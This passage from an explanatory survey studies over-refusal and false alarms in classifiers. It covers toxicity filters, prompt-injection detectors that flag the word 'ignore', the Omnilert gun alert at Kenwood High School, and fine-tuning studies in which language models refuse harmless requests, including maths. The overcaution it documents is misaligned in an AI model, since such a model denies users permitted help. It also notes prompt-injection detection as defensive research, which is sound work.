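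To fill the gap, they checked 51 identity terms and added harmless text containing the worst affected ones, until the toxic share of texts containing each of those terms matched that of the whole dataset. The text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They labelled a sample of 1,000 to check, and 99.5% were harmless. They also matched the lengths of the comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. In total they added 4,620 texts, 3.6% of the original training set. Balancing "gay" alone would have taken about 3,200 of them.

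They also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles. Adding any harmless text lowers the base rate of toxicity slightly, in this case reducing the odds by about 4%, and the control had the same reduction without the identity words. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. For each term they took the gap between its false-alarm rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps:

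> false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall false-alarm rate − false-alarm rate for the term|

The total was 74.13 for the original filter, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the version with targeted examples. A single filter's total for 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these figures are presumably sums over all ten runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The corresponding total for missed toxic sentences also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73. The AUC on ordinary comments was 0.96 for all three versions.

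The control makes this strong evidence that the filter's error came from what it had learned about particular words and not from its base rate, because the same amount of harmless text brought no improvement unless it contained those words. However, the measure only records how unevenly a filter treats different terms. A filter that wrongly flagged half the harmless sentences for every term would still get a perfect score of zero.

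The repair left more than two thirds of the unevenness in place, and it depends on someone listing the affected words in advance. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) names three possible sources of error that extra examples may not remove: the mix of people who use a site, the prejudices of those who label its comments, and the way researchers choose which comments to label. Researchers have also found filters that rate inoffensive remarks in African American English as toxic. If the labellers misjudged such remarks, adding more comments labelled by the same people would reinforce the error. Routine testing on comments from the same pool can miss all of these problems, and the original Wikipedia filter looked excellent on its ordinary test set.

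The harm from these false alarms depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if the site deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss gay life there. But if moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same error gets harmless comments containing "gay" published sooner than others.

### Injection detectors and the word "ignore"

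*Prompt injection* is text that someone plants in a language model's input to hijack the model. Many operators use a small classifier to block suspected injections before they reach the model. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that these detectors often react to single words, much as some language models refuse harmless requests because of one alarming term. ProtectAIv2, then the leading open detector, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Its attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to its calculations, were concentrated on "ignore".

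To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words typical of injections. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of normal requests, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences around the remaining words, 113 with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. After another automatic check, people reviewed every sentence to make sure it was harmless, so any alarm on this test is a false one.

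The table compares false alarms on NotInject with those on harmless text from two other benchmarks.

| Detector | False alarms on other harmless text | False alarms on NotInject |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% |
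| InjecGuard, after retraining | 14.3% | 12.7% |

PromptGuard flagged all but three of the 339 harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. It also flagged nearly three quarters of the other harmless text, and Deepset and Fmops flagged about two thirds of it, so the problem with these detectors was broader than sensitivity to certain words. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case of word bias because it raised three times as many false alarms when the suspicious words were present.

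The developers of these detectors have not released their training data, so the best evidence about the cause comes from the detector Li and Liu trained themselves. Their training set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, a ratio of almost four to one. The first version of the detector, trained before they added the last few hundred attacks, still flagged 84 of the NotInject sentences.

Li and Liu then added 435 more attacks to cover file formats the first version had rarely encountered. False alarms on NotInject rose from 84 to 121, but the rate on the other harmless text fell from 21.5% to 18.6%. A change in the base rate can't explain this, because the new examples raised the training odds of an attack by only about 3%, and an inflated base rate would have increased both kinds of false alarm. The extra attacks seem to have strengthened the link between certain words and an alarm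 while helping the detector with everything else. Li and Liu give a single figure for each version, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

Li and Liu's repair resembles the one for comment filters, except that nobody has to list the words. They fed the trained detector every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so the detector must give too much weight to any word that sets off an alarm. The language model wrote 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of these words, and Li and Liu added them to the data and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 121 to 43, and the detector caught no fewer attacks than before. When they continued training the existing detector instead, false alarms fell only to 108.

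Results on NotInject probably overstate the benefit of this repair somewhat, because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences, using the same kind of instructions, and real users write differently. But false alarms also fell on the other benchmarks, from 18.6% to 14.3%, and those sentences came from elsewhere.

The problem has eased since 2024 but has not gone away. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the same detector under a new name. Instructions for a third-party build, Hugging Face's *PIGuard onnx*, recommend blocking a text only when the predicted probability of injection is at least 0.9, because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. Raising the threshold is the one-constant correction again, applied to a detector that its developers had already retrained to reduce false alarms. Kholkar and Ahuja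 (2025), in *CAPTURE*, instead trained a detector on context-dependent examples, which greatly reduced false alarms on their own tests.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates on NotInject for newer guard models. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one suspicious word and 12 of the 113 with three, and two other guards showed a milder rise. These models screen for unsafe content in general, so words typical of injections may affect them less than they affect a specialised detector. Their low rates are therefore not good evidence that specialised detectors have improved as much. The rise with each added word suggests that some of these guards still respond partly to the number of suspicious words.

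### Norman and the inkblots

Norman is a much better-known demonstration of skewed training, but we can learn less from it. The MIT Media Lab presented this image-captioning system in 2018 and named it after the killer in the film *Psycho*. Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan trained it on captions from a Reddit forum devoted to deaths. They left out the forum's pictures for ethical reasons and, according to one report in the AI Incident Database, paired the captions with inkblots instead.

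They then showed Rorschach inkblots, the ambiguous shapes that psychologists have used in personality tests, to Norman and to a standard captioning network trained on MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. According to a second report in the AI Incident Database, the standard network's captions included a vase of flowers and a group of people standing together, while Norman's included a man shot dead in front of his wife and a man electrocuted.

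Norman could hardly have described anything but deaths, because a captioning network composes descriptions like those in its training data, and Norman's training data consisted entirely of deaths. In the odds formula, a base rate of 100% means infinite odds, which no evidence can reduce. Norman also had no neutral option, such as reporting an ink stain or declining to describe the picture. If its makers did pair the captions with inkblots in training, it had also learned to associate deaths with the kind of image they tested it on.

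No one can count false alarms in this test, because an inkblot has no correct caption. Describing one as a vase of flowers is no more accurate than describing it as an electrocution. The standard network also described things that weren't there, but its training data was more pleasant. The Media Lab correctly concludes from the comparison that the same method can produce very different captions from different data. Discover's *Psychopath AI Offers a Cautionary Tale for Technologists* goes further and concludes that training matters more than the algorithm. The experiment can't support that, because it used only one kind of algorithm.

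Almost every practical detector trains on a mixture of dangerous and harmless examples and can classify an input as harmless. For these detectors, it would be useful to know how quickly false alarms increase as the share of dangerous examples grows. Norman's makers could have investigated this by training several networks with, say, 1%, 10% and 50% of captions about death, then counting the deaths each network wrongly reported in ordinary photographs.

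### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, then handcuffed and searched him. He had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches security-camera footage for firearms, had flagged him as possibly armed.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The software issued its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a police department official had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, about 17 minutes after the cancellation.

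The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the video. With the video enlarged, the text message cancelling the alert would be easy to miss. Fifteen people had received the original alert, and the inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

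Accounts of why the software raised the alarm differ. An Omnilert spokesman said that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it had made it look like a gun (Griffin, 2025, *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Omnilert's reviewers had made the same mistake and forwarded the image to the district. When police showed the student the image, he said it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of his hand, which held an unidentified object, and not to the bag. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. The company expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

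That defence has some merit for the alert itself. The inspector general found that the software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even a very accurate detector could produce that record, so it doesn't prove that this one was badly trained. The inspector general put the number of cameras at 9,500. Suppose, for illustration, that each shows the software one person a minute for ten hours a day, or 5.7 million people a day in total. If the software wrongly flags one in a million, it will raise about six false alarms a day, or just over 1,000 in a school year of 180 days. If five real guns come into view during the year and the software catches them all, only about 0.5% of its alerts will be correct.

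Sending those alerts would not necessarily be overcautious either. A 1% chance of a gun justifies asking someone to look at an image if missing a gun is at least 99 times as bad as wasting a minute of a reviewer's time, which hardly anyone would dispute. Sending armed officers to confront a teenager does far more harm if the alarm is false, so it requires a much higher probability. The district's review was supposed to separate the two decisions, and on this occasion the reviewers correctly dismissed the alert within two minutes. The police came because the principal later acted on the dismissed alert.

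Skewed training could still have contributed. Four students allege in a lawsuit that the software flagged the bag with 90% confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which cites the Guardian. A calibrated detector is wrong in one out of ten cases at that score, so this error alone doesn't show that the score was too high. But if alerts typically scored near 90% and fewer than 1% of them needed the police, the scores would be far too high. An inflated base rate of guns in the training data could cause this. Suppose one in a thousand objects that the software examines is a gun, but the developers trained it on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects. A score of 90% would then correspond to a real probability of about 0.9% that the object is a gun.

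Omnilert has described its training data without giving counts, so it is unknown whether anything like that happened. Around the product's launch in 2020, Omnilert's chief executive said in Vice's *Gun Detection AI Is Being Trained With Homemade Active Shooter Videos* that the company used computer-generated scenes, Hollywood films, and home videos of employees carrying real and toy guns. In the talk *Omnilert Gun Detect*, Green (2024), the company's director of artificial intelligence, instead called the training data "100% organic" and promised equal attention to teaching the software what to ignore. An undated company page, *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches*, adds that the footage comes from thousands of real cameras and includes everyday objects.

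The company also writes there that good training requires a "balanced dataset". That could mean equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, or a good variety of scenes. There is no public information on how many of the harmless examples show a hand holding a phone, a wallet or a snack at an angle that suggests a pistol. If there are too few, the detector has the same problem as the comment filter. Omnilert and the district could largely settle this with records they presumably hold. They could compare the scores of past alerts with what reviewers found to see whether the scores are inflated, and sort the false alarms by object and hand position to see whether particular harmless sights keep causing them.

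Experience elsewhere with the same software does not settle whether it is overcautious. In January 2025 it failed to detect the gun in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school. According to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville*, the company's chief executive blamed the shooter's position relative to the cameras. A detector can be overcautious in general and still miss a gun that its cameras don't show clearly. In Charles County, Maryland, the head of school security told Griffin that his district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents after alerts about toy weapons, so he may not count those as errors. His district sends alerts only to its security team, so a mistaken alert is less likely to reach the police by accident.

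The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, arguing that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. That argument is incomplete because a detector can have a higher false-alarm rate for one group without receiving race as an input, for example if it handles dark skin poorly in dim light. Checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups, as Dixon and colleagues did between identity terms.

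The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, they accuse the company of negligence. They want the court to bar the county's schools from using such software until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Those procedures could prevent another armed response to a cancelled alert, but they would not change how often the software mistakes a harmless object for a gun.

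## Language models fine-tuned on refusals

A chat model can write a refusal itself, without a separate filter. Developers teach it to refuse through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In safety fine-tuning, the examples pair harmful requests (the failure data here) with refusals, and harmless requests with helpful answers. Researchers can change these examples and retrain a small open model in a few hours, so the causes of over-refusal are much better studied than those of false alarms in security cameras.

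Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*. For one example, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. It is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is 1 in 100. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) combines the two kinds of example like this:

> total loss = α × average loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × average loss on harmless requests

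The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at α = 1 the model trains only on refusals. The paper used α = 0.2, with 256 harmful requests and a larger number of harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

Because each part is an average, α acts like a base rate. However many examples there are of each kind, the model trains as if one request in five were harmful. If, for illustration, only one request in a thousand were harmful in actual use, the odds formula would give an inflation factor of about 250. This estimate is rough because fine-tuning is brief and starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about language.

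### More refusals, more false alarms

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found the first clear sign that the amount of refusal data matters, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on each mixture. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the model's replies to harmful requests much safer, and its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

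They also tested the model on 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. These came from an early version of XSTest, a test set for over-refusal. The more safety examples the model had trained on, the more of these requests it treated as dangerous. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training set, it gave overcautious replies to more than half of the requests.

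An inflated base rate could produce this pattern by itself, because a question about killing weeds is already closer to the refusal threshold than a question about the weather. Bianchi and colleagues instead suspected that the training set contained too few harmless requests that sound alarming. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because they never varied the kind of harmless example.

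They also trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same material rewritten as instructions to produce a guide. The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, apparently because they had learned to refuse partly based on how a request was phrased.

### What remains when the harm is removed

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learns from harmful requests besides the harm itself. Most of the words in such a request are harmless. One of the paper's training examples asks for step-by-step help breaking into a locked filing cabinet in an office and stealing sensitive documents. Training links refusal to the office, the cabinet, the documents and the request for step-by-step help, as well as to the crime.

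GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each training request and wrote a new request that kept those events without the harm. If it declined to answer the new request, it wrote another. The filing cabinet request became a question about how to open the cabinet and fetch documents legally and securely. The paper calls these new requests *refusal triggers*. GPT-4o also reworded each one at three increasing distances from the original. The furthest version of the filing cabinet request is about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

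The main test used an "uncensored" Llama 3, which had already been modified to stop refusing, so nearly all its later refusals came from the new training. The table shows how often it refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same events in other words | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| May drop one detail | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
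| May drop several details | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The column for α = 1 is weak evidence about triggers because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything, much as Norman's captions described nothing but deaths. The last column is more informative because this model had also trained on answers. It refused less often as requests became less related to the training examples, but still refused 45% of the most loosely related ones. Rewording a trigger while keeping its events made almost no difference. This model was therefore reacting to what the request was about, unlike the injection detectors, which reacted to the single word "ignore".

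Llama 2 showed a similar decline at α = 0.2, from 66.94% to 31.73%. Its developers had already trained it for safety, and before any new training it refused 22.18% of the triggers and 3.21% of the loosest versions, so some of the decline predated the new training.

Xue and colleagues then measured how similar harmless questions are to refusal triggers inside Llama 2. Each layer of a language model turns a request into a long list of numbers called its *hidden state*. The *cosine similarity* of two hidden states is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers compared harmless questions from Koala, a collection of ordinary chat requests, each with its 5 to 20 nearest refusal triggers, and averaged the similarity over the 15th and later layers. The questions that Llama 2 refused were more similar to the triggers than the ones it answered.

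They read this as evidence that triggers act as anchors for refusal, but it is weaker evidence than the wording test. The model in this comparison had trained at α = 1, where it refused 95% of the triggers. The measurement comes from the end of the request and the later layers, where the hidden state may already reflect the model's upcoming reply. Two requests could therefore look alike there simply because the model is about to refuse both.

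### 22,000 generic examples against 248 matched ones

If refusal spreads through the harmless parts of harmful requests, the remedy is to train the model to answer those parts. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the same refusals with two sets of harmless examples. One set had about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, and the other had only 248 examples, built from the refusal triggers and paired with helpful answers.

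Before the safety training, the model refused none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths exercises. It refused 95.75% of them after training with 22,000 generic examples, but only 0.99% after training with the 248 matched examples, although those were not about maths. On a set of database tasks, it refused 99.1% with generic examples and 5.4% with matched ones.

A difference in base rate cannot explain this. Xue and colleagues do not state which α they used in this comparison, but they say they follow the earlier paper, which used 0.2. If the loss averages over each kind of example, harmful requests had 20% of the weight in both versions. If it sums over them, as Xue and colleagues write it, the 256 or so refusals had about 0.3% of the weight when combined with the generic examples and about 20% when combined with the matched ones. The model that refused nearly everything would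 then have had by far the lower base rate of refusals in training.

The protection therefore depended on whether the harmless examples covered the region near the boundary, where requests share most of their content with harmful ones but differ in intent, and not on the number of examples. Xue and colleagues also found that a few missing details undid most of the benefit. They built harmless sets from the reworded triggers as well and tested the resulting models on the ordinary questions in Koala. The model refused 21.11% of these questions with the original triggers, 54.56% with triggers that might have lost one detail, and 60.34% with the loosest versions, which is about as many as with Alpaca (57.22%).

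It is still strange that a model would refuse maths. Xue and colleagues attribute the improvement on technical tasks to words such as "inject" and "drop", which are ordinary in database work but suspicious elsewhere. That doesn't explain why a model would refuse a sum about apples. Similarity to the triggers doesn't explain it either, since a maths exercise is much less like the filing cabinet than a question about office documents is, and at α = 0.2 the model refused fewer than half of the office-document questions.

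More likely, the model learned to tell the two collections apart by something other than harm. Alpaca's instructions have their own typical subjects, length and style. A model can reduce its loss by answering whatever looks like Alpaca and refusing everything else, and a maths exercise may not look enough like Alpaca. Matched examples rule out this shortcut because they differ from the harmful requests in little except the harm. King and Zeng's liver cancer example has the same problem. Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by training on generic examples rewritten in the style of the harmful requests.

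The near-total refusal of maths was also not typical. The table gives results for all four set-ups. The look-alikes are hard cases from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that seem harmful. The last column averages three tests.

| Model and training | Harmless examples | Maths refused | Look-alikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | before training | 0% | 16.83% | 83.4% |
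| | generic | 95.75% | 99.85% | 0.5% |
| | matched | 0.99% | 59.21% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | before training | 0% | 10.39% | 85.5% |
| | generic | 30.4% | 99.55% | 0.3% |
| | matched | 0% | 51.55% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, prefilled fine-tuning | before training | 0.23% | 4.93% | 48.7% |
| | generic | 51.18% | 99.85% | 7.2% |
| | matched | 0.99% | 55.34% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | before training | 0% | 16.83% | 83.4% |
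| | generic | 0% | 98.48% | 2.8% |
| | matched | 0% | 57.09% | 13.3% |

(In prefilled fine-tuning, the training reply begins with a few words of compliance before it turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a rule scores them.)

With generic examples, refusal of maths ranged from 0% to 95.75%, depending on the model and the method. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 Alpaca instructions, so one example in five was harmful. Their models still solved about 56% of the GSM8K problems, so they cannot have refused nearly all of them. However, each problem came with eight worked solutions, which may have steered the models towards answering.

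The results for look-alikes are more consistent. Models trained with generic examples all refused at least 98% of them. Matched examples lowered this to between 52% and 59%, a large improvement but still a poor result. Xue and colleagues' figures for ordinary fine-tuning do not support their claim that their method reduces refusals to below the level before training. Before training, Llama 3 refused 5% of Koala questions and 16.83% of look-alikes, far fewer than after training with matched examples.

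Training with the matched examples also led the models to answer more harmful requests. Llama 3 answered 7.95% of the harmful requests in SorryBench, one of the three harmful-request tests, compared with 1.36% after training with generic examples. The increase was largest with reinforcement learning, from 8.22% to 25.33%. For Llama 3 with ordinary fine-tuning, refusals of harmless requests fell by an average of about 61 percentage points across the five harmless-request tests, while answers to harmful requests rose by an average of about 4 points across the three harmful-request tests. If harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in use, the model trained with generic examples would be preferable only if answering a harmful request were far worse than refusing a harmless one.

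All these figures come from counting replies that contain stock phrases such as an apology. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (November 2026) found that this method misses refusals by fine-tuned models, to a degree that depends on their style, and so avoids it. A model that learned to decline in unusual words would seem more helpful and less safe than it is, because any reply to a harmful request that lacks a stock phrase is counted as an answer. The count also doesn't measure whether the maths answers were right. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

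### Pairs on either side of the line

A later experiment avoids the keyword problem and reaches a similar conclusion about coverage. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that refuses to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answers factual questions about the same election. They used Qwen3-8B, and a second model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

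They first trained the model on about 40,000 harmful political requests paired with refusals, with no harmless examples. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its share of unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 2%, although its training had been entirely about politics.

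The researchers then generated harmless counterparts to harmful requests, with the same subject but a different aim, and added about 5,000 of them to one training set. On 1,539 new harmless requests near the boundary, refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%. On the 1,539 harmful requests paired with them, correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Harmful examples still outnumbered harmless ones in training by at least three to one, so a training set can evidently be very skewed without causing many false refusals near the boundary, if the harmless examples are well chosen. The evidence covers only one subject and one model, and this comparison had no control with 5,000 generic examples in place of the pairs.

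The replies in the harmless examples also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general requests with answers from another source, then tried almost exactly the same requests with answers that Qwen3 had written itself and a checker had approved. Switching to Qwen3's own answers reduced refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one set-up and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, though unsafe replies increased modestly. The number and subject of the requests had not changed, so over-refusal must depend on more than which requests a model trains on.

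Adding look-alikes does not always help this much. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed the method of Bianchi and colleagues with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, then added harmless look-alikes from XSTest. The share of XSTest look-alikes that Qwen2.5 7B answered rose from 66% to 74%, so it still refused about a quarter of them even though it had trained on them.

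XSTest has only 250 such requests, so they made up little more than 1% of the training set, while the matched examples in the experiment by Xue and colleagues were the only harmless ones their model had. The XSTest requests were also not counterparts of the 1,000 harmful ones. Nobody has yet varied matching and share of the training data separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from each.

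### How a refusal spreads from one request to another

Lu and colleagues explain the spread through *gradients*. The gradient for a request lists, for every parameter of the model, how much a small increase in that parameter would raise the log-probability of refusing. A training step on harmful request A moves the parameters along A's gradient. The effect on another request, B, is then approximately

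> change in log-probability of refusing B ≈ step size × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model had just two parameters, with a gradient of (3, 1) for a harmful request, (2, 1) for a look-alike and (−1, 2) for a maths problem. The products are 7 for the look-alike and −1 for the maths problem. With a step size of 0.01, one lesson in refusing the harmful request makes refusal of the look-alike about 7% more likely and refusal of the maths problem about 1% less likely.

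To measure this in a real model, researchers took 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary instructions, and estimated a closely related quantity for the first word of the reply. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes stayed high throughout safety training, so ordinary fine-tuning never separated the two, and refusals of both rose together. Refusal also became more likely for ordinary requests. For a question about how hurricanes form, its probability reached about 10% during training, though the model kept answering. An inflated base rate would cause a general rise like this, and the look-alikes rose further.

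The remedy, *contrastive refinement*, adds a stage before the usual safety training. This stage pushes apart the hidden states of harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. The table shows the share of OR-Bench look-alikes that each model answered. None of these were in the training data.

| Model | Safety training alone | Look-alikes added to the training set | Contrastive stage first |
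|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

For the two larger models, the share of safe replies to harmful requests changed by no more than two percentage points. Llama 3 lost some general ability, and its score on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%. The contrastive stage and the enlarged training set used the same XSTest look-alikes, so the advantage of the contrastive stage comes from how it used them. The stage also reduced the gradient similarity, as intended. This is the closest thing to a causal test of the gradient account, though the extra stage also changed other things in the model.

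In an earlier study, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (November 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to separate 100 harmful requests from 100 ordinary ones by their hidden states. The probe was accurate in three models. When given 100 harmless requests of a kind that models often refuse, it classed most of them as harmful. The researchers argue that similar hidden states lead to similar gradients, so any training against harmful requests also pushes harmless requests that resemble them towards refusal.

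Their remedy gives less weight in training to the harmful requests that most resemble harmless look-alikes. It worked well on Llama 3, where the average refusal rate for look-alikes fell from 40.3% to 25.4% and the success rate of attempts to trick the model into harmful answers fell from 13.7% to 8.6%. It made Mistral 7B much safer but raised refusals from 13.5% to 21.0%, and it changed little on Qwen2.5.

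The probe does not prove that a model is unable to tell look-alikes from harmful requests. It was trained on harmful requests and everyday instructions, which differ in subject as well as in danger. If it mostly learned to recognise alarming subjects, it would classify look-alikes as harmful even if the hidden states contained enough information to separate the two. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states of Llama 2 in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* and found that the two kinds of request were visibly distinct at a middle layer but increasingly overlapped in deeper ones. The information that separates them seems to be present partway through the model but to have less influence on the reply.

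Chen and colleagues also address why over-refusal persists when the training set includes look-alikes with helpful answers, which the other accounts leave unexplained. They found that the gradients of harmful examples lie mostly along a few shared directions, so their effects add up, while the gradients of harmless examples are more scattered. The combined gradient of the harmful examples was more similar to the gradient for refusing a look-alike than to the gradient for answering it. Each round of training on harmful requests therefore makes refusing the look-alike more likely relative to answering it, and the look-alike's own training example has to counteract this.

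The harmful examples may pull together partly because their replies are so alike. A helpful answer about weeds has little in common with one about photography, but a burglar and a forger can get the same refusal word for word. Kim and Kim tested the effect of the replies by keeping the harmful requests fixed and changing only the refusals, which usually consist of a stock apology followed by reasons. After training on the full replies, Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the XSTest look-alikes. It answered 71% when they removed the apology and left the reasons, and 80% when the reasons referred specifically to the request. Just moving the apology to the end of the reply raised the figure from 39% to 60%.

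The loss of safety was small. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another with reasons alone. The requests and their numbers were the same throughout, so neither the base rate nor the choice of harmless examples can explain the difference. A stock apology fits any request, so a model can learn to produce it without learning what was wrong with the request. Reasons that mention counterfeit money are harder to apply to an unrelated question.

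In all these accounts, training on harmful requests changes a model's replies to harmless requests that resemble them because the model processes the two in partly similar ways. The accounts differ on where the similarity lies, and Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, show that it may vary by task. They studied Llama 3.1 on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a sentence about poison gas. Refusals of harmful requests corresponded to nearly the same direction in the hidden states whatever the request. Needless refusals corresponded to directions that varied by task and, on average, overlapped only partly with the direction for harmful requests (cosine similarity 0.41 at one layer). If the similarity does vary by task, matched examples that teach a model to answer questions about filing cabinets may do little to stop it from refusing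 to translate a text that mentions a crime.

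## How often released language models refuse harmless requests

The fine-tuning experiments show that refusal data can make a small model turn down maths homework, but they don't measure how often released models refuse harmless requests. That rate depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. Most models answer nearly all everyday requests, so researchers test them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

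### Questions that only sound dangerous

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones. The resemblance takes ten forms, such as words with two meanings and violence in video games. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing as few words of the harmless ones as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that avoid false refusals only by answering everything.

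Two people labelled each reply. They counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer was wrong. They counted a reply that declined or offered only alternatives as a full refusal. A partial refusal mixed compliance and refusal, such as when a model objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time. The labellers agreed on 94% to 98% of replies, depending on the model.

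Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, the same model fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%. About half of its false refusals depended on those instructions, so a refusal rate doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model write the requests. Mixtral, which has few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five that were meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were safe, and about 80,000 passed. One was a request for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered. A separate hard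 set contains about 1,000 requests that at least three leading models had refused. To detect refusals, the researchers searched for stock phrases in replies to the full set and had GPT-4 judge replies to the hard set.

By their estimate, up to 1.8% of the approved requests could be harmful. That is about 1,400 requests, more than the hard set contains. The hard set consists of requests that several models refused, and models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so these mistakes would tend to end up there. Some of the refusals counted as false in the hard set may therefore be correct.

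### The May 2026 audit

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though its full results list 22. The models include several generations of Llama and Qwen as well as regional models such as Airavata, from India. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Besides XSTest and OR-Bench, the audit used ToxiGen, which contains hateful and harmless statements about social groups, and BOLD, a mostly harmless set of prompts drawn from Wikipedia. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

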